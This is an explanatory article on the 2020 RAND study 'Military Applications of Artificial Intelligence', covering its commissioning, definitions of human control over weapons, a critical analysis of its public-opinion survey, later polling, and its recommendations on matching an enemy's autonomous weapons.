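# The 2020 RAND report "Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence": origins and method

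## Why the Air Force commissioned the study

*Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence: Ethical Concerns in an Uncertain World* is a study of how armed forces might use artificial intelligence (AI), what ethical and practical dangers that brings, and what the United States Air Force should do about them. The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit American research organisation, published it in April 2020. Forrest E. Morgan, Benjamin Boudreaux, Andrew J. Lohn, Mark Ashby, Christian Curriden, Kelly Klima and Derek Grossman wrote it for Project AIR FORCE, the RAND division that serves as the Air Force's federally funded centre for studies and analyses. RAND describes the division's analyses as independent, although the Air Force is both the customer and the body that would act on them.

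Two of the report's authors had already studied how conflicts get out of hand. Morgan, a political scientist, had worked on deterrence, escalation and crisis stability, according to the author's note in his *Dancing with the Bear* (2012), a paper on conflict with Russia. One earlier project grew out of a 2004 Air Force war game in which escalation ran out of control, surprising both players and controllers. The Air Force asked for a study of the problem, which led to the RAND book *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008). In it, Morgan and four co-authors distinguished deliberate escalation from two kinds that nobody intends. A commander may take a step without realising that the enemy will treat it as an escalation, or a crew may bomb the wrong target. *Dangerous Thresholds* called it almost axiomatic that "weapons do not escalate; rather, people escalate with weapons", though weapons that pick their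 own targets put that in some doubt.

The World Economic Forum (2018) reported that Lohn, an engineer, had used AI to route drones and identify whale calls. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Geist and Lohn drew on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants from nuclear security, AI research, industry and government. Participants in the second workshop discussed whether AI could track an enemy's nuclear launchers well enough to threaten them all, which would undermine the assurance that any attack brings retaliation. A subgroup made up mostly of nuclear experts thought it could, but another, which included a prominent machine-learning researcher, thought the enemy could fool the software. Geist and Lohn thought the risk did not depend on which subgroup was right, because such a system "needs only to be perceived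 as capable to be destabilizing".

### The commission and its five questions

Kenneth Bray, who had flown U-2 reconnaissance planes, commissioned the study as Director of Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance Resources at Air Force headquarters. His field involved gathering and analyzing information from aircraft, satellites and other sensors. The U.S. Air Force's biography *Kenneth E. Bray* lists him from January 2017 as acting associate deputy chief of staff for the same field, and does not include the director title that Morgan and colleagues use.

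Captain Michael Kanaan was Bray's action officer for the study. He had led an intelligence campaign for the American operation in Syria and Iraq, according to a Government Executive biography. By December 2018 he was the Air Force's lead for AI, as C4ISRNET reported in *Now the Air Force has an artificial intelligence team*. In June 2019 Kanaan said that the service had spent almost three years bringing AI into its operations, according to *The Air Force's Five Principles to Advance Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from DSIAC, a Defense Department information centre. That would mean the effort began in the second half of 2016, so the Air Force had probably started to adopt AI by the time it ordered a study of the ethics.

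Morgan and colleagues set out to answer five questions:

1. Which significant military uses of AI exist already or should appear within 10 to 15 years, and what benefits and risks do they bring?
2. What legal, moral or ethical problems would such systems raise, and how sensitive are US citizens to them?
3. Which military uses of AI are China and Russia pursuing, and would their leaders accept norms or agreements that limit those uses?
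4. Do ethical or cultural limits leave China, Russia or the United States with weaknesses that an opponent could exploit?
5. How can the Air Force get the most benefit from military AI while reducing its risks?

According to Morgan and colleagues, one of the principal concerns that motivated the study was that the United States might restrain its military AI while China and Russia did not. Objections to machines that kill might lead US leaders to regulate the technology or hold it back, which could put the country at a disadvantage in war. Morgan and colleagues argue that Air Force leaders need to understand the risks of not using such weapons as well as the risks of using them. Readers can also infer something about the recommendations from the fifth question, because answering it requires accepting that the Air Force will use AI in some form, though the second question leaves room to object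 to particular systems.

### The setting in 2017 and 2018

AI had recently begun to do things that specialists had not expected until much later. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Go has 361 possible opening moves, compared with 20 in chess, and AI researchers had thought such a win was another decade away. Programs like AlphaGo learn from rewards for good decisions, whereas older ones followed rules written by programmers. Morgan and colleagues saw the match as a sign of how far machine learning had come, but they still thought it "very aspirational" to apply game-playing AI to military strategy.

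In September 2017, a month before the research began, President Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". In *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?*, Lohn and Geist (2018) read this as a recognition of AI's military significance, and saw Chinese and American programmes as stoking fears of an arms race. In the Air Force study, Morgan and colleagues, including Lohn, were more careful, noting that Putin was not speaking directly about weapons. They still expected the military consequences to be substantial.

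Businesses and universities were making most of the advances in AI, and the RAND team expected future military systems to be largely adaptations of commercial ones. That gave technology companies' staff some power over the Pentagon's plans. In April 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven, which uses AI to find objects in drone video, because the drones were recording far more than analysts could watch. Within six months the software was helping to process intelligence in the fight against Islamic State. Google worked on Maven under contract, and in the spring of 2018 more than 4,000 of its employees reportedly signed a letter asking for a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology".

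Google decided not to renew the Maven contract. In June 2018 it published principles that rule out AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people but allow other work with the military. Morgan and colleagues point out that Maven was not an autonomous weapon of the kind that earlier protests had targeted, including a 2015 open letter that almost 4,000 researchers signed. Google's staff objected to image recognition because the military would use it.

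Little evidence links the commission to Maven, although both concerned reconnaissance data and date from about the same time. Morgan and colleagues do not mention Maven when they explain why the Air Force wanted the study, so any connection is an inference from the shared subject. Maven belonged to the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence, as its former director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, told a Senate subcommittee in Shanahan (2019). He ran it from April 2017 to December 2018, throughout RAND's research, according to the U.S. Air Force's biography *Lieutenant General John N.T. "Jack" Shanahan*. Bray had worked in the Under Secretary's office in 2012 and 2013, years before Maven existed, but in 2017 he was at Air Force headquarters. The Google protest cannot have been the cause, because the Air Force ordered the study as a project for fiscal year 2017, which ended that September,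 and the protest came the following spring, when the research was half done.

### How much control a person keeps

Morgan and colleagues use a broad definition of AI from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, which describes it as the ability of computers to do tasks that normally require human intelligence. Once machines do a task routinely, it drops out of the definition, which is why hardly anyone now calls tax-filing software AI. The researchers find it more useful to talk about autonomy, meaning how much freedom a system has in carrying out its task. Nearly all real systems fall between a machine that follows a complete script, which has very little autonomy, and one that works without rules or boundaries, which would be fully autonomous.

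With weapons, engineers describe the degree of autonomy by the place of a person in "the loop". The loop is the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the Air Force colonel John Boyd described in the 1980s, and the critical step is the decision to attack:

- **Human in the loop:** the weapon may find targets and line them up, but a person must approve each attack.
- **Human on the loop:** the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
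- **Human out of the loop:** nobody can intervene.

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without a human authorising each attack. Diplomats call such weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS.

Often these are different settings on the same machine. Aegis, a missile-defence system on US warships, has two modes in which an operator must approve each shot and a third, for attacks too heavy for operators to manage, in which the operator only supervises. The crew can change modes by pushing a button. Morgan and colleagues argue that in other weapons a software update or a change in procedure may be enough, although a quick conversion can make a system unsafe if its designers did not plan for it. Even without any change, a person on the loop is in practice out of the loop if the weapon acts faster than they can react.

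The experts RAND interviewed thought that ethical restraint might hold while an enemy refrained from using autonomous weapons, and might loosen once the enemy began using them. But an observer who sees a missile hit its target may be unable to tell whether a person approved the shot, and a treaty inspector would face the same difficulty. This makes the worry about unequal restraint harder to resolve.

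Autonomy also matters in systems that don't fire weapons. Specialists distinguish autonomy in motion, in machines that act in the physical world, from autonomy at rest, in software that analyses or advises. Morgan and colleagues think the software may not be the safer of the two, though it can look that way. A program might identify a building as an enemy post, and analysts might pass the finding up the chain of command. A general could then order a strike believing that human judgement had shaped the decision, without knowing how much of the case came from an algorithm. Maven is autonomy at rest, so an intelligence directorate would have had its own reasons to ask about ethics, even if it never bought a weapon.

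### The rules already in place

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, already governs any weapon that uses AI. Fighters must distinguish civilians from combatants, aim only at military objectives, and take precautions to avoid harming civilians. Any civilian harm they cause must not be out of proportion to the military goal. Human Rights Watch and other critics say that a machine cannot meet these duties. They argue that it cannot read the body language that distinguishes a frightened civilian from an attacker, and that weighing lives against a military objective requires ethical judgement, which no amount of data can supply.

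Defenders reply that the argument rules out only some uses, since a weapon that works under the sea or against an isolated military target may never come near a civilian. Morgan and colleagues do not settle the dispute. They report the Pentagon's interpretation, from its *Law of War Manual*, that no law forbids autonomy in weapons and that the legal duties fall on the people who use a weapon rather than on the weapon itself.

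US policy on autonomous weapons dates from 2012, when the Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon must also finish its attack within the time its commander intended; otherwise it must break off or ask for further instructions. The requirement for human judgment does not specify a person's place in the loop. Many campaigners and scholars prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which American diplomats reject as too subjective. "Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence" describes "appropriate" as somewhat nebulous too.

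Abroad, states were discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty in force since 1983. Members can add protocols against particular arms, as they have for blinding lasers. The talks began informally in 2014 and moved to a formal group of governmental experts in 2017. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of advocacy groups, counted 26 countries in favour of a ban. But in August 2018, as the RAND team was finishing its work, no treaty that would restrain all the major powers equally was in sight. Austria, Brazil and Chile pushed for treaty negotiations that month, while the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom opposed any new legal instrument. China had proposed a ban, but defined the weapons so narrowly that Morgan and colleagues doubted it would constrain China.

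### From delivery to publication

The research ran from October 2017 to September 2018. RAND shared the results with the Air Force on 27 September and issued a draft on 10 October, which formal peer reviewers and Air Force specialists then reviewed. Approval for public distribution came in March 2020, about 17 months after delivery. Morgan and colleagues record the gap but do not explain it. Someone worked on the text in the meantime, because a footnote on nuclear stability cites an article of 7 December 2018, but the footnote does not show how much else changed.

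"Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence" warns in its preface, summary and introduction that, because of the delay before publication, it does not describe the state of the subject when it was published. New organisations had appeared since the work was finished, and expert and public opinion may have changed. One example is the Air Force's own AI team, which, according to Kanaan, was still in its infancy in December 2018. The authors believed the report was still a useful record of opinion, but it is safest to read its statements about current programmes and attitudes as statements about 2018.

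The published text has eight chapters. After an introduction, Chapter 2 explains the technology and its military uses, and Chapter 3 sorts the risks into ethical, operational and strategic ones. Chapters 4 to 6 cover the United States, China and Russia. Chapter 7 presents a survey of the American public, and Chapter 8 contains the findings and recommendations. Two appendices describe the methods used for the expert interviews and the survey. Morgan and colleagues leave out the long-term dangers of artificial general intelligence, hypothetical AI that could match or surpass people in all areas. They thought a hostile superintelligence unlikely within their horizon of 10 to 15 years, which ends between 2028 and 2033 if counted from 2018.

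## The survey of the American public

RAND's interviews with experts covered the benefits and risks of military AI, but they could not show what the American public would accept. Morgan and colleagues surveyed the public partly for political reasons. They argue that citizens in a democracy can press their government to change course or rally behind its decision, and that phones and social media now let them see far more of what their armed forces do. Leaders who know the public's ethical limits can plan operations that stay within them.

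Public opinion may also have legal weight. The Martens Clause first appeared in the preamble to the 1899 Hague Convention. Under its modern version, civilians and combatants in cases that no treaty covers remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about what the public conscience is, and a poll may not be able to measure it. Some critics nonetheless argue that the clause already prohibits autonomous weapons because the public opposes them. Morgan and colleagues thought there was too little American data to assess that claim.

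### Two earlier surveys

Morgan and colleagues found two surveys to build on. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, ran hers in 2013, after Human Rights Watch had used the Martens Clause to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. She asked 1,000 Americans two questions through the polling company YouGov and published the results in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. Of those who answered, 55% opposed such weapons, 26% favoured them and 18% were unsure, while 53% supported the new campaign for a ban. Opposition was highest among active-duty troops. Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers in their own words, and many of those who were unsure leaned towards caution. Supporters of the weapons most often mentioned protecting American troops.

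Michael Horowitz, also a political scientist, tested whether that opposition would persist once people heard reasons for the weapons. He recruited 1,043 Americans on Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Of those asked a plain question, 48% opposed autonomous weapons and 38% supported them. Support was higher among those who first read, for example, that the weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Horowitz argued that opinion was still malleable, so it was too early to say that the weapons offended the public conscience.

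Carpenter rejected that conclusion in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). She argued that Horowitz had measured when people will set moral concerns aside for practical reasons, rather than measuring their conscience. He had also given respondents only reasons to support the weapons, without telling them that the weapons might malfunction or kill civilians. Horowitz replied that Carpenter's survey had already established public opposition, so he had set out to find its limits. He added that most people know little about the subject and will hear about it from politicians and campaigners who frame it one way or another.

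This dispute is relevant to RAND's survey because Morgan and colleagues also put military circumstances into their statements. But they mostly asked whether an action was "ethically permissible", which is closer to a question of conscience than asking whether people support it. They wrongly describe Carpenter's and Horowitz's earlier samples as random. YouGov matched Carpenter's respondents to the population on traits such as age, race and party, and Horowitz calls his own a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach.

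### How RAND ran its survey

The questionnaire had 26 statements and nine demographic questions. The statements came from vignettes, short invented military scenarios that the team had first asked experts to judge. For the survey it cut them from paragraphs to single sentences in plain language. About 30 RAND employees took a pilot version and helped refine the wording. Nine statements were general, such as "War is always wrong", and the other 17 described things the US military might do. Respondents rated each on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5), and could skip any of them. The statements came in random order, and the team worded some in reverse to keep people who tend to agree with everything from skewing the results.

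RAND recruited respondents on MTurk, as Horowitz had, and paid each of them $0.71 for a task it expected to take ten minutes, or about $4.26 an hour. Only people registered in the United States could take part. Morgan and colleagues saw only a remote chance that a foreign government had faked responses to skew the results, because they had not announced the survey and had left it online for only a few hours. The short window also limited the sample to people who were looking for tasks at that time.

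The report's summary gives the number of people surveyed as approximately 2,500. The appendix, which is the better guide because it has exact counts, gives 2,047 responses, of which the team analysed 1,586. It removed:

- the fastest 10% and the slowest 10% of responses;
- those with the same answer throughout;
- those that skipped more than 75% of the questions;
- any others that appeared to be in bad faith.

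The two speed rules alone would have removed about 400 of the 461 discarded responses. Dropping the fastest respondents makes sense, because they may not have read the statements. The slowest may have been distracted, but some may have been careful readers. A fixed percentage cutoff also removes the same number of people no matter how many answered badly.

### What respondents accepted and rejected

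The table gives the main results, with the statements shortened. "May" stands for "it is ethically permissible for the U.S. military to".

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Mean (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May use a computer program to locate enemy targets | 87% | 6% | 4.26 |
| May use autonomous weapons when the enemy is winning with them | 67% | 13% | 3.82 |
| May continue to invest in AI for military use | 63% | 16% | 3.69 |
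| The US should work with other countries to ban autonomous weapons | 53% | 22% | 3.52 |
| May use a swarm of armed autonomous drones to attack enemy combatants | 45% | 33% | 3.15 |
| May use autonomous weapons when the enemy is winning without them | 40% | 36% | 3.05 |
| May use missiles that find and destroy targets without human authorisation | 17% | 70% | 2.20 |
| The same, close to civilians | 15% | 72% | 2.13 |

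Most people wanted both more investment in military AI and a ban on autonomous weapons. These views are compatible because the investment statement covers any military use of AI, and autonomous weapons are only one such use. Even among respondents who agreed that war is always wrong, 49% supported continued investment.

The proportions of respondents for and against roughly reversed when the missiles could strike only with human authorisation. Another pair of statements described a fighter jet that takes over when its pilot loses concentration. Respondents largely approved if the jet then flew home, with a mean of 4.06, but the mean fell to 2.75 if it went on to destroy the remaining targets. They were also much more accepting of drones attacking other drones than of drones attacking people.

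The most unpopular idea in the survey was making fake videos of foreign leaders in compromising situations. More than 76% of respondents objected to it, and nearly half of all respondents strongly disagreed. Using autonomous missiles close to civilians drew slightly less opposition.

On the general statements, 57% of respondents agreed that autonomous weapons are ethically prohibited because they cannot be held accountable or punished, and 46% agreed that they are prohibited because they violate the dignity of human life. 53% expected the weapons to make war more likely. Although 63% expected them to be more accurate and precise than humans, opinion was almost evenly balanced on whether they would make more mistakes, with a mean of 2.95. Respondents may have thought that a weapon could hit its target precisely but select the wrong target, or some may have tended to agree with most statements.

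Morgan and colleagues also ran an exploratory factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements that the same people tend to answer alike. It produced three groups, which together accounted for 47% of the variation in answers. The first covered general ethics, including dignity, accountability and a ban. The second covered uses that the researchers describe as nonlethal, such as finding targets and advising commanders. The third covered uses with few constraints, including both the fake videos and the missiles that need no authorisation. So a person's general view of autonomous weapons was a limited guide to their view of targeting software.

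Respondents could add comments at the end, and over 30% wrote more than 100 characters. RAND's text-analysis software picked out phrases that recurred unusually often, including "save lives", "slippery slope" and "without human authorization". Morgan and colleagues take the last phrase as a sign of how much people care about keeping a human in the loop. The phrase is weaker evidence than the unprompted explanations Carpenter collected, because respondents had just read it several times in the statements.

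### Losing a battle, or facing an enemy's autonomous weapons

Morgan and colleagues conclude that people become more willing to use autonomous weapons when US forces are losing, and especially when the enemy is using them. They later use this result to justify matching an enemy's escalation.

The survey provides good evidence that the enemy's use of autonomous weapons affects opinion. Two statements differ only in whether the enemy is winning with or without these weapons, and agreement rose from 40% when the enemy lacked them to 67% when it used them. Everyone rated both statements, whereas different people saw different versions in Horowitz's experiment. Some respondents may therefore have noticed the contrast and exaggerated it in their answers, but a gap of 27 points is hard to explain that way.

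The evidence that losing a battle raises support is weak. Morgan and colleagues compare the 40% who agreed with the statement about losing with the 17% who accepted missiles that strike without human authorisation. But only the missile statement makes clear that nobody approves the attack, so some respondents may have pictured a supervised weapon when they read the statement about losing. A fairer comparison might be the statement about a swarm of armed drones attacking enemy combatants, which also leaves out human approval but does not mention a losing battle. On that comparison, losing did not raise support, since 45% agreed with the drone statement.

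### How well the sample represents Americans

The sample overrepresented Democrats (44%, compared with 31% nationally), men (56%, compared with 49%) and white people (75%, compared with 61%), and underrepresented Hispanic people (6%, compared with 18%). More than half of respondents had at least a four-year degree, compared with 30% of the population. The report's percentages are unweighted, so they reflect these imbalances.

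The report's tables can be used to check roughly how much the political imbalance affected the results. On the ban, Democrats averaged 3.69, Independents 3.57 and Republicans 3.05. Weighting those means by each group's share of the sample gives 3.51, and weighting them by national shares gives 3.48. The change is small because the extra Democrats mostly took the place of Independents, who also favoured a ban. The same correction raises the mean for continued investment from 3.71 to 3.73. Women favoured a ban more than men did, and correcting for sex raises the ban mean slightly, from 3.52 to 3.54.

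Education could matter more. Carpenter reported in Duck of Minerva that highly educated people were among the strongest opponents of autonomous weapons, which suggests that the surplus of graduates in RAND's sample may have inflated support for a ban. RAND did not break down its answers by education, so nobody can correct for this using the published tables.

The sample was also younger than the American adult population. Morgan and colleagues call it a bit younger, comparing its mean age of 36 with a national median of 38, but that median includes children, so the gap with adults is wider. Respondents over 50 were more favourable to military AI than those under 30, with means of 3.97 and 3.54 on continued investment, so a sample that matched the adult population in age would probably have been more supportive.

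None of these corrections can deal with whatever else distinguishes people who do small tasks on MTurk from people who do not. They may, for instance, be more at ease with computers. For the same reason, the margin of error in the report is too reassuring. Morgan and colleagues give 2 percentage points for two results, those on fake videos and on missiles near civilians. That is about what the standard formula for a random sample gives:

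1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here *p* is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer and *n* is the number of respondents. For the fake videos, *p* is 0.76 and *n* is 1,576, so the margin of error is 2.1 percentage points. The formula covers only the chance error in a random sample. MTurk workers choose their own tasks, so the true error could be larger by an amount that can't be calculated from the formula.

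### Where the text and the tables disagree

Chapter 7 states that respondents with military experience felt more strongly than others that autonomous weapons should be banned, in keeping with Carpenter's findings. The figures in the appendix do not support this. Mean support for a ban was slightly lower among people with military experience (3.45) than among those who had worked in government (3.55) or those who had done neither (3.53), and the differences are not statistically significant.

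On other statements, people with military experience were clearly more permissive. They averaged 2.88 on missiles that strike without authorisation, compared with 2.13 for people with neither kind of experience, even though they were more likely to expect autonomous weapons to make mistakes. This differs from Carpenter's results, possibly because she found the strongest opposition among active-duty troops, whereas RAND's group included veterans.

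The reported figures on whether software may advise commanders on how to attack targets also conflict. In the text, 58% agreed and 11% disagreed, but the appendix gives a mean of 3.93 and a standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread, of 1.04. With those percentages, a mean of 3.93 would require a standard deviation of at least 1.10. If 11% did disagree, at least about 65% must have agreed. A figure of 78% would fit, so someone may have mistyped a digit, but that is a guess. Either way, the text probably understates support for this kind of software.

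Morgan and colleagues infer from the strong support for software that locates targets or advises commanders that few Americans are anxious about Air Force efforts such as Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone video. But the survey's statement about finding targets describes "a computer program" that analyses data, and mentions neither AI nor Maven. The Google employees who objected to Maven knew what it was and who would use it. Respondents who accepted a computer program might have felt differently about AI that scans drone video for the military, but the survey did not include a question about this.

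### Opinion since 2018

Later polls support RAND's finding that Americans want a person to approve lethal force. Morning Consult polled 1,976 adults in February 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use of Anthropic's systems. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 79% said a human should always make the final decision. While 21% wanted the country to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, 49% wanted it to research them without deploying them.

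In early March, Morning Consult polled 2,200 adults for the advocacy group ARI, and 73% supported requiring a human operator's approval before an AI-powered system can take a life (*National Tracking Poll*, 2026). The ARI and ITIF figures are close to the 70% who rejected unauthorised missiles in RAND's survey. However, both sponsors had a stake in the debate, and more than half of ITIF's respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

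Other surveys have also supported RAND's finding that Americans are more willing to accept AI weapons if an enemy has them. Brookings, a Washington research institute, found views on AI in warfare divided, with support rising if adversaries were developing it. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults about AI-enabled autonomous weapons in spring 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 48% opposed US development of such weapons and 39% supported it. When asked to suppose that other nations had developed them first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. Gallup asked about developing the weapons and RAND about using them in battle, but the answers in both surveys shifted in the same direction.

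Recent polling on targeting software is much less favourable than RAND's 87%. In March 2026, 36% of Americans supported the military using AI to select targets and 51% opposed it, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Interviewers reached 1,397 adults by dialling random telephone numbers, so the margin of error of 3.3 points has a firmer basis than RAND's. Republicans supported this use by 56% to 27% and Democrats opposed it by 72% to 20%, whereas both groups in RAND's survey strongly accepted a program that locates targets. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, but the questions also differ, since selecting a target sounds more like a decision than locating one.

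A nine-country survey from January 2026 suggests that the wording matters. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 1,000 people in each country, including the United States, to rate six military uses of AI from 1 to 7. On average, Americans rated using AI to "identify potential targets for future air strikes" above the midpoint, even though the statement mentioned AI.

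The lowest-rated use in every country was a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. The system was described in the statement as a defence system, which may have raised its ratings, since RAND's respondents were also more lenient about defensive uses.

Opposition looked stronger outside the United States in a poll taken soon after RAND finished its research. Ipsos surveyed 26 countries in December 2018 and found 61% against lethal autonomous weapons and 22% in favour (Human Rights Watch, 2019). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch coordinates, paid for the poll. Opinion in many countries is more relevant to the Martens Clause than opinion in one, so RAND's survey of Americans could not have settled the argument about the clause.

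Jungherr and colleagues found that the best predictor of people's answers was whether they thought AI was good for society in general. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was associated with lower support for the fully autonomous system, but was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together. Americans have recently become more pessimistic about AI's effect on society. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. This pessimism may be reducing support for military AI, though a survey taken at a single time cannot show whether one causes the other.

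## The recommendations and how the report was received

In their final chapter, Morgan and colleagues drew seven findings and six recommendations from public documents, interviews with experts and the survey, although the chapter's introduction mentions only five recommendations. The experts they interviewed disagreed about how fast military AI would develop. Morgan and colleagues described three possibilities. AI could advance so rapidly that people would be unable to control the machines, it could stall as in earlier "AI winters", or it could progress steadily. They thought steady progress was the most likely and expected it to leave time for careful thought about human control. But they feared that competition would lead states to rush systems into service before making them safe, and they did not expect an international ban in the near term.

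Three of the recommendations are for the leaders of the Air Force and the Office of the Secretary of Defense:

1. Organise, train and equip forces for a world in which military AI is common.
2. Understand the ethical concerns of technologists, companies and the public, for example through regular surveys.
3. Tell the public what the military is doing to limit the ethical risks.

The other three are for the Air Force, the Joint Staff and other defence bodies, working with the State Department:

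4. Follow the CCW talks and track how governments' positions change.
5. Cooperate with allies on technology and align policies with theirs, with compatible rules of engagement as the eventual aim.
6. Explore ways to build confidence and reduce risk with China, Russia and other states that are developing military AI.

Morgan and colleagues want the Air Force to continue developing AI wherever that helps it carry out its missions, and they expect most of the work to be nonlethal. None of their recommendations would require it to give up a particular kind of system. The recommendations also don't mention fake videos of foreign leaders, the most unpopular idea in the survey.

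### Where three of the recommendations come from

The advice on training comes most clearly from the interviews. Experts who discussed the risks of military AI tended to name three: dangerous mistakes, a greater chance of war, and operators who trust the software too much. Morgan and colleagues therefore recommend realistic training, so that operators trust their systems neither too much nor too little. They also want officers to learn when a person should be in, on or out of the loop. The interviews are good evidence that experts worry about overconfidence, but the interviewers asked about benefits and risks rather than remedies, so the answers are not evidence that training cures it.

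Morgan and colleagues base their case for public outreach on the survey, Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, and an interview with James Dubik, a retired Army lieutenant general whom they thank for the idea. They argue that the Pentagon mostly develops the kinds of AI that the public minds least, such as defensive systems and data analysis, and that people who know only sensational press stories may not realise this. The survey could not test that explanation, because it measured opinion once and gave respondents no new information. Horowitz's earlier experiment is better evidence, since support rose among people who had read reasons for the weapons. But better information might not have won over the Google employees who protested against Maven.

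Morgan and colleagues also want outreach to prevent a backlash against "killer robots" that would lead to limits on what the military may do. Their recommendations allow the Air Force to survey the public either to respond to its concerns, which might lead to a change of plans, or to prevent limits, which might change only the Air Force's message.

The proposal to approach China and Russia is based on documents and on reasoning about the two governments' interests. Morgan and colleagues could not tell how sincere those governments were about humanitarian concerns, so they looked for reasons to cooperate that did not depend on sincerity. No leader wants unreliable weapons, or weapons that hackers can take over or terrorists can copy, and leaders who value central control may want them even less. They infer that the United States, China and Russia could work together on safety standards, testing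 and preventing the spread of such systems. The shared interest is plausible, but a government that wants safe weapons may still refuse to show a rival how it tests them.

### Matching an enemy's autonomous weapons

At the end of the chapter, Morgan and colleagues say that a person should authorise each use of lethal force in most cases. They accept that this will be impractical in some situations, and add that if an enemy begins using fully autonomous weapons, US forces "should be able to match this escalation", within the law of armed conflict.

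It isn't clear what this would permit. *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* recommends that LAWS run "semiautonomously", with a person approving each attack, but a weapon that needs such approval is not autonomous by the usual definition. It also recommends that every system have an override that lets commanders intervene promptly. If the override works, a person is on the loop, and the weapon is not fully autonomous in the sense used earlier in the study. Perhaps the recommendations are meant for weapons that can change modes and have an override that may fail when communications do. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the vocabulary has remained a problem for the Pentagon.

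One reason to allow matching is speed. A force that waits for a person to approve each shot may lose to one that does not, and its own troops would suffer for the delay. Jamming is a weaker reason. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues for cheap, fully autonomous weapons that can finish a mission where communications are impossible, and calls them necessary for a US defence of the island. But an enemy can jam radio links without having any autonomous weapons of its own, so jamming supports autonomy in certain places, whatever the enemy uses, and does little to support a rule about matching.

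The main objection is that matching an enemy's autonomous weapons would worsen the "race to the bottom" in safety that Morgan and colleagues fear. They also infer from their survey that wars will tend to escalate when both sides have autonomous weapons. To be able to match an enemy, the United States would have to build and test fully autonomous weapons in advance, and a rival that noticed would have a reason to do the same.

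If both sides followed the same rule, each would hold back until the other launched an autonomous strike. That could be stable if each side could tell when this had happened, but an approved strike and an autonomous one can look alike from outside. A mistaken suspicion could then end restraint on both sides. The final chapter does not specify what evidence a commander would need to conclude that the enemy had launched an autonomous strike.

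Morgan and colleagues list the conflict among the tensions that US leaders will have to manage, and their confidence-building proposals are partly meant to ease it. They also cite the survey as a sign that the public understands the need to match an enemy. The survey does show that people tolerate autonomous weapons more when the enemy uses them, but public tolerance doesn't show whether matching the enemy would make a war harder to control.

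The report's rule would fit its evidence better if it were limited to defence against other weapons. The argument from speed is strongest when a weapon has to stop other weapons, and survey respondents had few objections to autonomous weapons that destroy only other autonomous weapons. With this limit, US forces could match an enemy's autonomy in defence without letting machines decide to attack people.

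### No exploitable weakness

The study began with the question of whether ethical or cultural limits give an opponent something to exploit. Morgan and colleagues found no specific weakness of this kind in China, Russia or the United States "at this time".

The worry behind the question was widespread. *Does the U.S. Face an AI Ethics Gap?*, a January 2019 commentary by Boudreaux, one of the report's authors, called it an "ethics gap" and compared it to the Cold War fear of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

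The study's result does not rule out such a gap, because public documents and the team's 29 interviews with experts could easily miss a weakness that a government wanted to hide. The authors also limit the finding to the time of their research. But the result does mean that the advice to stay at the forefront of military AI needs another justification. Morgan and colleagues base it on the speed of the technology and the consequences of falling behind.

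### A quiet reception

The report appears to have attracted little press coverage. *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, a long Undark article from late 2023, mentions it only to introduce Boudreaux as a co-author. The article does not praise or criticize the report, or describe its findings, interviews or survey.

Boudreaux's remarks in Undark resemble the report's advice. He called AI systems "brittle and unreliable", said that the United States should demonstrate its commitment to using them responsibly, and described pressure not to be more restrained than adversaries. Because he helped write the report, his remarks are not an independent assessment of it, and later research and events are a better test.

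RAND soon returned to the subject when Congress and the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked it how well the Defense Department could build, buy and test AI on a large scale. In *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021) drew on dozens of interviews to assess the department in six areas, including data, talent and organisation. They found no agreed definition of AI, but they did estimate timing. They expected large-scale use within five years of 2019 for office tasks such as managing health records, in five to ten years for most support work such as Maven, and after more than ten years for most AI in weapons.

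Tarraf and colleagues also concluded that existing testing methods could not ensure that AI systems were safe. This complicates the advice on outreach. Morgan and colleagues wanted leaders to stress the rigour of their weapon reviews and to be more open about testing, but that openness would also have exposed the limits of the tests.

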